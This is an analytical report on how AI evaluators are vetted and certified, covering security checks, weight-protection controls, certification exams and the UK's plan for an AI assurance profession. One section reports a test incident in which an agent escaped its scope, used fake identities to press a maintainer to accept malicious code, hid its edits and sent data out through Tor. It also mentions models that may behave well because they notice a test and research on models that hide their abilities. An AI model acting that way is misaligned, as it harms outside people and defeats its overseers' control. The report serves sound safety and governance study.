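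Just Security proposes to vary the check with the harm a person could do. The model is the technology control plan, a document in which companies that handle export-controlled technology set out who may see it and under what conditions. Defence contractors and chip makers have used such plans for decades. In an AI company, the checks would have three tiers:

- For most people, the company would check their immigration status and look for their names on government lists of restricted parties.
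- People who query unreleased models, or who run biological, nuclear or cyber tests, would face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The review would cover regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire. The company would judge it by factors borrowed from the clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and money trouble, and would keep checking afterwards.

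Just Security's proposal is meant for developers' employees, but it would also work for outside evaluators because its tiers depend on a person's access, not on who employs them.

Lin falls into the middle tier. She would have to explain her weekly phone calls to her parents in Chengdu, but a reviewer could decide that these contacts pose little risk. She would therefore have a chance of approval that she wouldn't have under a clearance rule. The review would also catch an American with worrying business ties, whom a rule based only on nationality would miss.

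Export law could still keep her from the tests she knows best. Each licence covers one person, takes time and may come with conditions. The US government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to receive information covered by its list of military technology. A company cannot always predict whether that list will cover a model's answer, so Just Security expects that companies may have to exclude people like Lin from some weapons tests. She could still test whether models deceive their users. A green card would remove the problem, because export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, but it would not make her eligible for a clearance.

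Companies also face limits on what they can investigate. Under a California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must describe the inquiry to that person, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

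Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already lists help with vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies. But a person rejected because of a secret recommendation may never learn why, and so may be unable to correct a mistake. The government at least gives a statement of reasons to people it denies a security clearance.

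### Controlling the room and the data

A developer can also rely less on Lin's trustworthiness by making it hard for anyone to take anything. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Evaluators can examine parts of a model through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. They can read documents in a supervised room and use accounts that expire automatically, while the company records which files they open.

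*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the cap is 10 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take more than three years, but the model's answers could still get out at several pages of text a second. These numbers are only an illustration, since the paper does not yet set a cap.

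A cap protects large files, but a training method that took a developer years to find might fit in a few sentences, which an evaluator could remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. A locked room would not solve Lin's problem with export law either, because the law applies as soon as she sees controlled information on a screen.

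These controls can weaken the audit. If the developer records every question Lin asks, it learns how she tests and could train later models to pass. Employees may also say less to an auditor when a company escort is listening. Some cryptographic tools would let evaluators run tests without seeing the model, but they are not yet efficient enough for the largest computations.

### Vetting at the highest level of security

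Thiergart and colleagues combine checks on people with controls on rooms in their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to withstand top-priority attacks from the most capable states. "SL5" is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024.

The draft sorts people into five sensitivity levels. Vetting ranges from basic checks at the lowest level to interviews with the person and their referees at the top two. Monitoring also increases, and the contracts become stricter, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to restrictions on what someone may do after leaving. Only people at the top level may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Someone from the top level must escort all other visitors throughout their visit, and the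 company logs what those visitors do.

An outside auditor would probably be one of the escorted visitors. The draft also bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights and requires the company to test and approve every program before it runs there. An auditor who noticed something odd inside the model could not write and run a few lines of code right away to investigate. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

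Thiergart and colleagues are not sure private vetting can stop spies from a capable state, and they think developers may need the government's help. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and how closely companies could monitor staff under privacy law in California and Illinois.

### What government testers require

Britain's AISI varies its checks by job. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and some roles need no national security vetting. Others require one of three levels of British vetting. The lower two, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance (SC), usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the highest, usually requires ten. Individual jobs can have stricter requirements, and one AISI advert for an SC post specified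 five years. Candidates don't need to hold a clearance when they apply, because the institute sponsors successful ones through the process.

AISI is much more restrictive about who can research chemical and biological risks. Its *Research Scientist* advert for that team is open only to people who can pass Developed Vetting, which the advert describes as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The British government's approach therefore roughly matches what Just Security recommends, with wide recruitment for most technical work and strict limits where the knowledge is most dangerous.

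CAISI, its American counterpart, appears not to have published a comparable guide to vetting its staff. Its employees go through federal background checks because it is part of the Commerce Department. Both institutes work with outside groups, but neither appears to publish the checks it requires of them, which leaves private evaluators with no official model to copy.

### How many people strict vetting shuts out

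The available figures cover researchers' birthplaces and education, not their citizenship. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

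Neither figure measures how many people could not get a clearance. Many immigrants become citizens, some Americans study abroad, and the conference figure includes researchers who work outside the United States. If half of the 70% were US citizens, for example, a clearance rule would exclude 35% of the leading researchers for their citizenship alone. The share among evaluators could be higher or lower.

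Citizens face obstacles too. For *Building AI Surge Capacity*, LawAI, a legal research group, interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and concluded that the US government could not bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks of a national security crisis. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, and often about a year or more.

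Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict the holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Drug use in the past year often disqualifies people, even if they used cannabis where state law allows it, and some agencies tolerate almost no past use. LawAI's interviewees thought these rules would exclude or discourage many people in Silicon Valley. Specialists with shares in AI companies would also be reluctant to sell them for a few weeks of government service.

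LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI specialists. The government would clear members in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year and call them up when it needed them. They would keep their ordinary jobs in between. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000 at the standard rate, so clearing 200 members would cost only about $1 million, before training and pay. LawAI also wants a fast track for AI specialists and more consistent rules on past drug use.

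A reserve might suit audits even better than crises, because governments know that new models will keep arriving. It would not help Lin, because LawAI's plan would only speed up clearance for people who already qualify, and it left changes to the citizenship rule for others to study. Recruitment could also depend on who ran the scheme, since several researchers at frontier companies told LawAI that they would be less willing to join one run by the Department of Homeland Security.

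### How strict the checks should be

Foreign spies would have good reason to approach evaluators. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the ways to steal a model. An evaluation group is usually much smaller than a developer but may work with several of them, so a spy who recruited one of its staff could learn about several companies' models. Any theft of model weights would also be permanent, because nobody can recall the stolen copies.

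Developers left to themselves may not vet outsiders strictly enough. Nevo points out that a company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and that spending heavily on security can put it behind rivals that don't. Nevo wants federal cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies to design the screening for people with sensitive access, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Technical controls are not yet enough, because no existing facility can make full use of frontier models and also defend them against the most capable states. Until one can, developers depend more on the honesty of the people they admit.

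Supporters of strict vetting can also argue that it need not exclude much talent. Few evaluators need the raw weights, and a country with thousands of AI researchers probably has a dozen who are both skilled and eligible.

One argument against vetting outside evaluators is that developers' own staff already have deep access, usually without a clearance. Suppose 600 employees and six outside evaluators can reach a model, and each is equally likely to steal it. The evaluators then account for about 1% of the risk. Vetting only them would barely make the model safer, but it might exclude the person who would have found a dangerous fault. Nevo and Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing strict checks for employees as well. Just Security objects that a system that presumes every foreign national is a risk would drive researchers abroad, with China the main alternative, and so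 damage the lead it was meant to protect.

Vetting also gives power to whoever controls it. A developer could use a vague security objection to reject an auditor it expects to be critical. A government could misuse this power too. Sexton observes that the June order against Anthropic followed another company's warning to officials about a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation, and that such decisions can look political. If officials could approve or reject auditors in secret, they would have one more way to favour some companies over others.

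Nobody has published data on how often vetted and unvetted evaluators leak, so neither side can show how much a stricter check improves security. By the arithmetic of rare events in the previous section, most of the people a strict check rejects will be honest. Rejecting honest people is easier to justify when the role would let them copy the weights than when it would only let them ask the model questions. A clearance makes sense for weapons tests that rely on classified facts, and a deep background check makes sense for work on raw weights. For most other tests, lighter checks combined with logging and expiring accounts would exclude far fewer good evaluators.

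A drawback of dividing a team this way is that the cleared members might be unable to tell their colleagues, let alone the public, why a model failed a weapons test. Everyone else would then have to take the result on trust.

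## Certification exams for individual AI auditors

The checks in the previous section help a developer judge whether an evaluator will leak its secrets, but not whether the evaluator can test a model. Certificates may offer evidence of that skill, and individuals can now earn several. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI systems, trains and examines ForHumanity Certified Auditors. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, offers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP) credential, which suits people who manage AI inside an organisation better than those who audit it from outside.

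### What each certificate requires

Only people who already hold an audit or accounting credential can earn AAIA. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, anyone with its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification is eligible. Holders of 15 other designations, mostly in accountancy, also qualify if they work in IT auditing or advising. CISA normally requires five years of relevant experience, although study can replace some of it.

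Helen, the hypothetical researcher who spent five years designing safety tests at a frontier developer, could not earn AAIA because she has never qualified as an accountant or IT auditor. Ruth, a hypothetical IT auditor who has checked banks' payment systems for ten years, could register today even though she has never tested a language model.

Ruth would have two and a half hours to answer 90 multiple-choice questions. Under ISACA's weighting, about 30 would cover governance and risk (33%), 41 AI operations (46%) and 19 auditing tools and techniques (21%). Techniques for testing AI are one of seven topics in AI operations, so they would account for about six questions if ISACA divided them evenly. Ruth could get all six wrong and still pass, because only her total score counts.

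ForHumanity doesn't require an earlier credential. Under its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems*, candidates take a Foundations course and at least one auditor course, in a subject such as the EU AI Act or New York City's rules on automated hiring tools. Each recorded lecture has a quiz, usually with ten questions. Candidates who reach 70% on all the quizzes may sit a supervised, closed-book exam.

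The courses teach ForHumanity's own audit criteria, which a company either meets or fails. Some criteria are mandatory, and others are recommendations that a company can ignore and still comply if it documents why it accepted the risk. The courses are good training for checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy, since the auditor learns what evidence to ask for. ForHumanity has suggested it might later require degrees or apprenticeships with existing auditors.

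Anyone can buy the AIGP exam. It has 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of which count towards the score, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*. They cover the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. One of its sample questions tests whether candidates know that an AI system is explainable when people can understand its inputs, outputs and functioning.

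| | AAIA | ForHumanity Certified Auditor | AIGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | CISA or a listed audit or accounting credential | Required courses and quizzes | Open to anyone |
| Format | 90 questions, 150 minutes | Supervised closed-book exam | 100 questions, 165 minutes |
| Topic weights | 33% governance and risk, 46% operations, 21% audit techniques | Vary with the course | A range of questions for each of four areas |
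| Pass mark | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 | 70% on the quizzes; no stated mark for the final exam | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 |
| Exam fee | $599 ($459 for members), plus $50 to apply | Varies with the course | $799 ($649 for members) |
| Renewal | 30 hours of AI training over three years, at least 10 a year; $35 a year ($20 for members) | Continuing education | 20 credits every two years; $250 for non-members |

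The AAIA renewal terms come from ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, which also requires holders to keep their original credential active. The AIGP fees and term come from IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)* lists the two-day Foundations course at €120 before tax, but much of the page is still placeholder text, so the price may not be final.

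Holders of AAIA and AIGP can renew by training alone. Someone who passed in 2026 could still hold either certificate in 2032 without taking another exam, even though AI models would be very different by then.

Neither certificate appears to have outside accreditation yet. Accreditors can check an issuer of personal certificates against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024. IAPP has this accreditation for several privacy certificates but not for AIGP, although it follows the same procedures for both (IAPP, 2025). ISACA's list of accredited certificates includes CISA but not AAIA. Accreditation would show that an issuer runs its exams properly, but not that the people who pass can audit well.

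### How examiners build an exam

Exam writers start by finding out what people in the job do. IAPP surveys many professionals, and a board of experts turns the answers into a list of topics. ISACA's outline for AAIA lists 23 tasks, such as evaluating a company's AI policies, its suppliers and its control over who can use a system.

This method works best for an established job. So few people audit frontier models that a survey of AI professionals would mostly reach people who do other work, and the exam topics would reflect that work. None of ISACA's 23 tasks mentions drawing out an ability that a model hides or stopping an agent from escaping a test.

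Experts then write questions on each topic, and the issuer tests new ones on real candidates without counting them toward the score. Strong candidates answer a good question correctly more often than weak candidates do. IAPP replaces about 10% to 15% of its exam content each year.

The issuer also has to set the passing score. In a common method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, experts imagine a candidate who is only just good enough for the job and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Here is an invented example with three experts and five questions.

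| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

The borderline candidate should get 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 3.15 questions right out of five, so the pass mark is 63%. If the experts had imagined a stronger candidate and put every estimate ten points higher, the pass mark would have been 73%. Experts thinking of an IT auditor on a first AI project will therefore set a lower mark than experts thinking of someone who leads a frontier audit, and experts who have never seen a frontier audit can only guess at what the leader of one would know.

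Issuers usually convert the number of right answers to a scaled score, so that results from easier and harder versions of an exam are comparable. In a hypothetical example in IAPP's handbook, 50 right answers out of 75 become a score of 300 out of 500, and 51 become 308. The score of 300 therefore means two-thirds of the answers were right, not 60%. ISACA's pass mark of 450 does not translate directly into a percentage either.

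### How many people who pass can do the job

A well-made exam can still pass many people who can't do the job. The number depends on the exam's validity and on how many of the applicants are capable. Psychologists have known this since at least 1939, when Taylor and Russell published tables for estimating how much a hiring test would help an employer.

Suppose 200 people sit an exam. A weak exam passes 80% of the people who could do the job and 30% of those who couldn't, while a strong one passes 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

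| | Half the applicants are capable | One applicant in ten is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Weak exam | 110 pass, 73% of them capable | 70 pass, 23% of them capable |
| Strong exam | 100 pass, 90% of them capable | 36 pass, 50% of them capable |

If 100 of the 200 applicants are capable, the weak exam passes 80 of them and 30 others. If only 20 are capable, the same exam passes 16 of them and 54 others, so most of the people with certificates can't do the work. Polygraphs were poor at finding spies for the same reason, since few of the people tested were spies.

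The right-hand column matters because employers may use one certificate for two different jobs. Perhaps half of all AAIA candidates could competently check a bank's policies on AI, since they already work as IT auditors. Probably far fewer could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. A certificate might therefore be good evidence that someone can do the first job but poor evidence that they can do the second. Raising the pass mark would help only if people who know more about governance are also better at testing models.

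### What a frontier audit demands

The skills that AI exams leave out are easiest to see in recent work by Britain's AISI.

Evaluators must first design a test that draws out what a model can do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents started without a login and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

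GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed, so an evaluator who stopped each run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results further. A badly configured router also made the test easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. An evaluator has to notice both the problems that understate a model's abilities and those that overstate them before reporting how dangerous it is.

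A model may also behave well because it has noticed the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly in an AISI test in July 2026, and newer models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be better training or awareness of the test. An auditor who can't tell these apart can't say whether the newer models are safer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods AISI is still developing to check whether models reliably follow the goals people intend. Examiners will struggle to write a question with one right answer about a problem that leading specialists still dispute.

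The July test is also a good exercise in statistics. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The five remaining models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, about nine each. This is weak evidence that any one of them is less prone to misbehave than Mythos 5, because a model exactly as prone would get through nine runs without incident about one time in eight (0.79 to the ninth power is 0.12). The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A textbook margin of error assumes that one run doesn't affect the next, so it would make the 21% figure look more certain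 than it is.

#### Containing the agent

The same incident shows what can happen when evaluators misjudge what an agent will do. AISI had followed two common practices. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to see the models' full abilities.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

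The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then shut down every run within an hour.

AISI traced the problem to several decisions of its own:

- Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
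- Nobody was monitoring the test live, so the alert came from general security monitoring.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going outside the permitted scope.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet to manipulate people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

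AISI is one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, and specialist firms make similar mistakes. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security company Irregular, explains that a web address the company had made up for a test turned out to belong to a real site. In a small fraction of cases, models considered attacking the site.

Ruth might have done better than Helen on part of this, because AISI's fixes for internet access and monitoring are ordinary security controls, and AAIA covers threats to AI systems and incident response. An IT auditor would probably have asked why an agent with hacking skills had open internet access and nobody watching it. Helen would be more likely to see that an impossible task could lead an agent to break the rules. An examiner could test both skills by giving candidates a written plan of the July test and asking them to find the flaws.

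### Practical exams for security testers

Companies that hire people to break into their systems face a similar problem, and examiners in that field have long tested candidates by having them do the work. Candidates for the OSCP, a well-known certificate from the training company OffSec, take a practical exam with no multiple-choice questions. They get just under 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another 24 to write a report.

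The British government combines such exams with other checks. Under its CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure. According to CREST, a professional body for security testing, every tester on a CHECK job must hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, with a higher title for team leaders. They must also hold a current technical certificate. NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced a list of approved exams with the professional titles.

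The Cyber Scheme runs exams at both levels and lets team leaders choose between networks and web applications. It quotes a candidate who welcomed being able to consult notes during the practical part. Open notes make the exam more like the job, where testers look things up all the time. ISACA and ForHumanity both ban notes.

A company also has to show NCSC examples of its work. The entry requirements listed by The Cyber Scheme include two recent test reports by the proposed team leader and security clearance for all testers. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, warns companies to expect frequent and detailed reviews of their reports. Unlike a one-off exam, these reviews can catch testers who become careless after passing. Nuclear inspectors, too, must demonstrate their skills on real inspections before they work alone.

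AI researchers have run something close to a practical exam for auditors. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. An examiner could set the same kind of problem and grade the answers, because whoever trained the model knows its objective. But the fourth team may have failed more because of its limited access than a lack of skill, so all candidates would need the same access for their marks to be comparable.

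Some skills may be too hard to test yet. In another 2025 exercise, Jordan Taylor and colleagues, working with AISI, trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Nearly everyone might fail an exam on this skill, including the best people available. A certifying body would learn more by asking candidates how confident they were in each answer and checking whether that confidence was justified.

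Practical exams also cost more to run and need frequent replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, but its successors solved it every time, so a problem that challenged evaluators could be out of date within months.

### Do certificates predict good work?

AAIA only began in 2025, so its holders have little track record to compare with other auditors' work. The evidence from older professions is better, but mixed.

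Medicine offers some of the strongest support for written exams. In 2024 Bradley Gray and colleagues studied nearly 7,000 newly qualified hospital doctors in the United States. Patients were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission if their doctor had scored in the top quarter on the specialist certification exam rather than the bottom quarter. Ratings from the doctors' supervisors during training did not predict deaths. But doctors' exams draw on decades of knowledge about which treatments work, and AI auditing has no comparable body of knowledge.

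The evidence from accountancy is less encouraging. US states began requiring new accountants to complete 150 credit hours of higher education, about a year more than a normal degree. John Barrios compared accountants who qualified before and after the change, and found that it reduced the number of people entering the profession without any clear improvement in quality. He studied the extra education and not the exam, but his findings suggest that entry conditions like ISACA's can exclude people such as Helen without making those who remain any better at testing models.

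A certificate also tells an employer nothing if its holder cheated, and staff at several large accounting firms have done so:

- In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined KPMG $50 million, partly because auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had also altered the exam software to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.
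- In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million. Forty-nine of its audit staff had sent or received answers to the ethics exam that accountants take to get or keep their licence. Hundreds more had cheated on training courses, and EY had misled investigators about the problem.
- In 2024 the US audit regulator fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff shared answers over five years. One of them was the firm's head of audit.

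These were experienced professionals at audit firms, and some of them cheated on ethics tests. The cases show that a firm's own training records are weak evidence of what its staff know, but not that the staff's audits were bad. Cheating is harder on supervised exams run by an outside body, although the ethics exam in the EY case was also run by an outside body.

### AI models can pass these exams

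In 2025 Zane Witherspoon and colleagues gave ten AI models IAPP's official practice exams, including the one for AIGP. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above IAPP's pass mark without looking anything up. Today's models are much more capable. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for AAIA or ForHumanity's exams, but those exams test similar knowledge in a similar way, so current models would probably pass them too.

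Remote testing makes it easier to cheat on certification exams. Candidates in most countries can take ISACA's AAIA exam at home while a supervisor watches by webcam, and IAPP also offers its AIGP exam remotely. ISACA makes candidates hold up a mirror or phone so that the supervisor can see the edges of their screen. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global accounting body, decided that such precautions were no longer enough and ended most remote exams in March 2026. KPMG's Australian firm has fined a partner for using AI to cheat on a training test about AI.

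The models' success on these exams also changes the value of a pass. An auditor who can't remember what a law requires can now ask a model, so memorizing the law is less valuable. But passing an exam does not mean that a model can replace an auditor. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, rated their AI agents' judgement well below that of human researchers. If a model can pass an exam but cannot yet do the job, the exam must leave out something the job requires.

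Practical exams are also vulnerable to AI assistance. A model that can take over a well-defended network in 15 hours could probably help a candidate through much of a hacking exam. Examiners could hold the exam in a supervised room without AI, but this would make it less realistic because auditors use AI in their work. They could instead allow AI and mark candidates on what they add to its work, for instance by planting an error in an AI-written analysis and checking whether candidates find it.

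### Asking for the skills in a team

A gatekeeper could also stop looking for every skill in one person. If each of the four skills a frontier audit needs were found in one applicant in ten, independently of the others, only one applicant in 10,000 would have all four. Skills tend to go together, so the actual share would be higher, but hiring four specialists would still be far easier for a firm.

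HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, expects a team assessing the security of an AI system to cover the necessary expertise between its members. Its guidelines list the areas needed, including AI technology, cybersecurity, risk management and the relevant law. HITRUST's working group, whose members came from firms such as PwC and Grant Thornton, chose not to recommend any AI certificate because the field was too new. In a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen also favours looking for the necessary expertise across a team.

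Under a team rule, Helen could design the tests, Ruth could check the network and the company's records, and a statistician could say how much the results prove. None of them would need to pass an exam in the others' subjects. Ruth's AAIA would count as evidence only for her part of the work.

A team can get round HITRUST's version. HITRUST tells assessors who have never assessed an AI system to consider placing a letter on file describing how they made up for the gap, such as by taking a training course. This is reasonable in a field where almost nobody has experience, but a firm with no relevant skills could write the same letter. A stricter rule would require the firm to name the person responsible for each skill and supply a sample of that person's earlier work.

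Someone also has to notice problems that fall between specialists' areas. AISI built its Zero Energy network with the security company SpecterOps, and NCSC helped review the design. Together they had as much relevant expertise as almost any team, but they still missed the faulty router.

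## The British plan to turn AI assurance into a profession

A company that wants to hire AI auditors has no official guide to which firms or certificates are any good. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out a plan to change this in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, which includes audits and other services such as impact assessments. The plan applies to all kinds of AI, including hiring tools, whereas Britain's AISI concentrates on the security risks of the most advanced models.

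### What was wrong with the market

DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy, or about 24 people and £1.9 million per company. The roadmap gives a narrower count of 161 assurance firms, so the size of the market depends heavily on which companies are included. DSIT thinks the market's value could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

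Buyers had little way to judge what these companies sold. Some certificates for AI auditors existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, and DSIT found it hard to judge their quality. Technical standards for AI were unfinished. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

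Assurance firms also struggled to hire. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses cost too much and taught too little of practical use. Clients often withheld data or documents for fear of exposing commercial secrets, and auditors and developers had few forums where they could work on new methods together.

### Three routes to quality

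DSIT considered giving an official mark to people, to methods or to firms.

| Route | Who or what earns the mark | Main attraction | DSIT's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person with the right skills | Firms can show that they employ qualified staff | Depends on a wider system of training and qualifications, and the profession's scope is hard to set |
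| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' audits become more consistent | Slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm | Buyers can look up firms with a recognised mark | Firms' services vary widely, and few standards exist to check them against |

DSIT uses "registration" to mean that an authority checks a person's skills and experience against a professional standard before admitting them to a register.

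DSIT gave priority to schemes for vetting people, and judged the market too immature for the other routes to deliver their full benefits. Its warning about process certification drew on cybersecurity, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year and the cost led many firms to opt out. DSIT also feared that certifying an audit method would imply a consensus among experts that did not exist and make it harder for firms to improve the method later.

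The same objection applies to certifying people, since an examiner who doesn't know the right way to test a model can't mark a candidate's answer. DSIT partly accepts this. It thinks setting up a regulated professional body immediately could be premature, and wants to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need. A certificate or register would follow, probably starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. Starting with the code of ethics makes sense because people can agree that an auditor should disclose payments from a client without agreeing on how to test a model, but the skills framework will be harder to write.

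### What the government has delivered

By December 2026 the government had set up the institutions it promised, but they appeared to have published none of the documents.

| Promise in September 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build the profession | Launched in June 2026 |
| A voluntary code of ethics | In preparation |
| A skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
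| A map of the information auditors need | In preparation |
| An £11 million innovation fund, open to applications from spring 2026 | £10.5 million contract for a new measurement centre; no sign of an open round by late September |
| A certification or registration scheme | Still under discussion |

The consortium has until about June 2027 to finish its first-year work, so it is not late by its own timetable. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the founding members. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group, which also includes the standards body BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group. The list includes no specialist evaluator of frontier models, such as METR or Apollo Research, although the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group.

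Several members of the consortium could gain from its recommendations. BCS expects that a professional register will probably be used to show who follows the code, and BCS would be an obvious candidate to run one. BSI already sells certification, and UKAS accredits the bodies that certify. These organisations know more than almost anyone about running such schemes, but they also have a reason to favour their own.

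The trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group. Its *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting that September, said the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. The topics listed for discussion included what the innovation fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

Much of the fund may already be committed. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, shows that the department awarded NPL a £10.5 million contract (before tax), without competition, to develop ways of testing AI. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million fund, about £500,000 is left for others. DSIT spent about that much on four teams in an earlier competition for ways to audit AI for bias.

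In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults reported by the Engineering Council, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. Three-quarters said they would trust an IT professional more for being on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. If the first AI assurance register requires only a promise to follow a code, people may take registration as evidence of skills that nobody has tested.

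### What practitioners think of certification

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked people working in the field what a profession would need. The study, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, drew on 15 interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, experts on standards and people who train or certify auditors. Those who agreed to be named included Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI and Christopher Painter of METR. The IAPP also took part.

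ForHumanity, BABL AI and the IAPP all sell training or certificates, so some interviewees stood to benefit from certification. Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. Only two of the 15 were listed as specialists in evaluating AI models, so the study is better evidence about ordinary AI audits than about frontier ones.

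According to the interviewees, certification helps most when a buyer cannot check a supplier directly. One of them worked with a multinational consulting firm that had asked a smaller company to get certified. The process was demanding, but afterwards the company could also work with many of the consulting firm's competitors. A certificate that many buyers accept saves each of them from repeating the checks and gives a small firm a way to compete with well-known ones.

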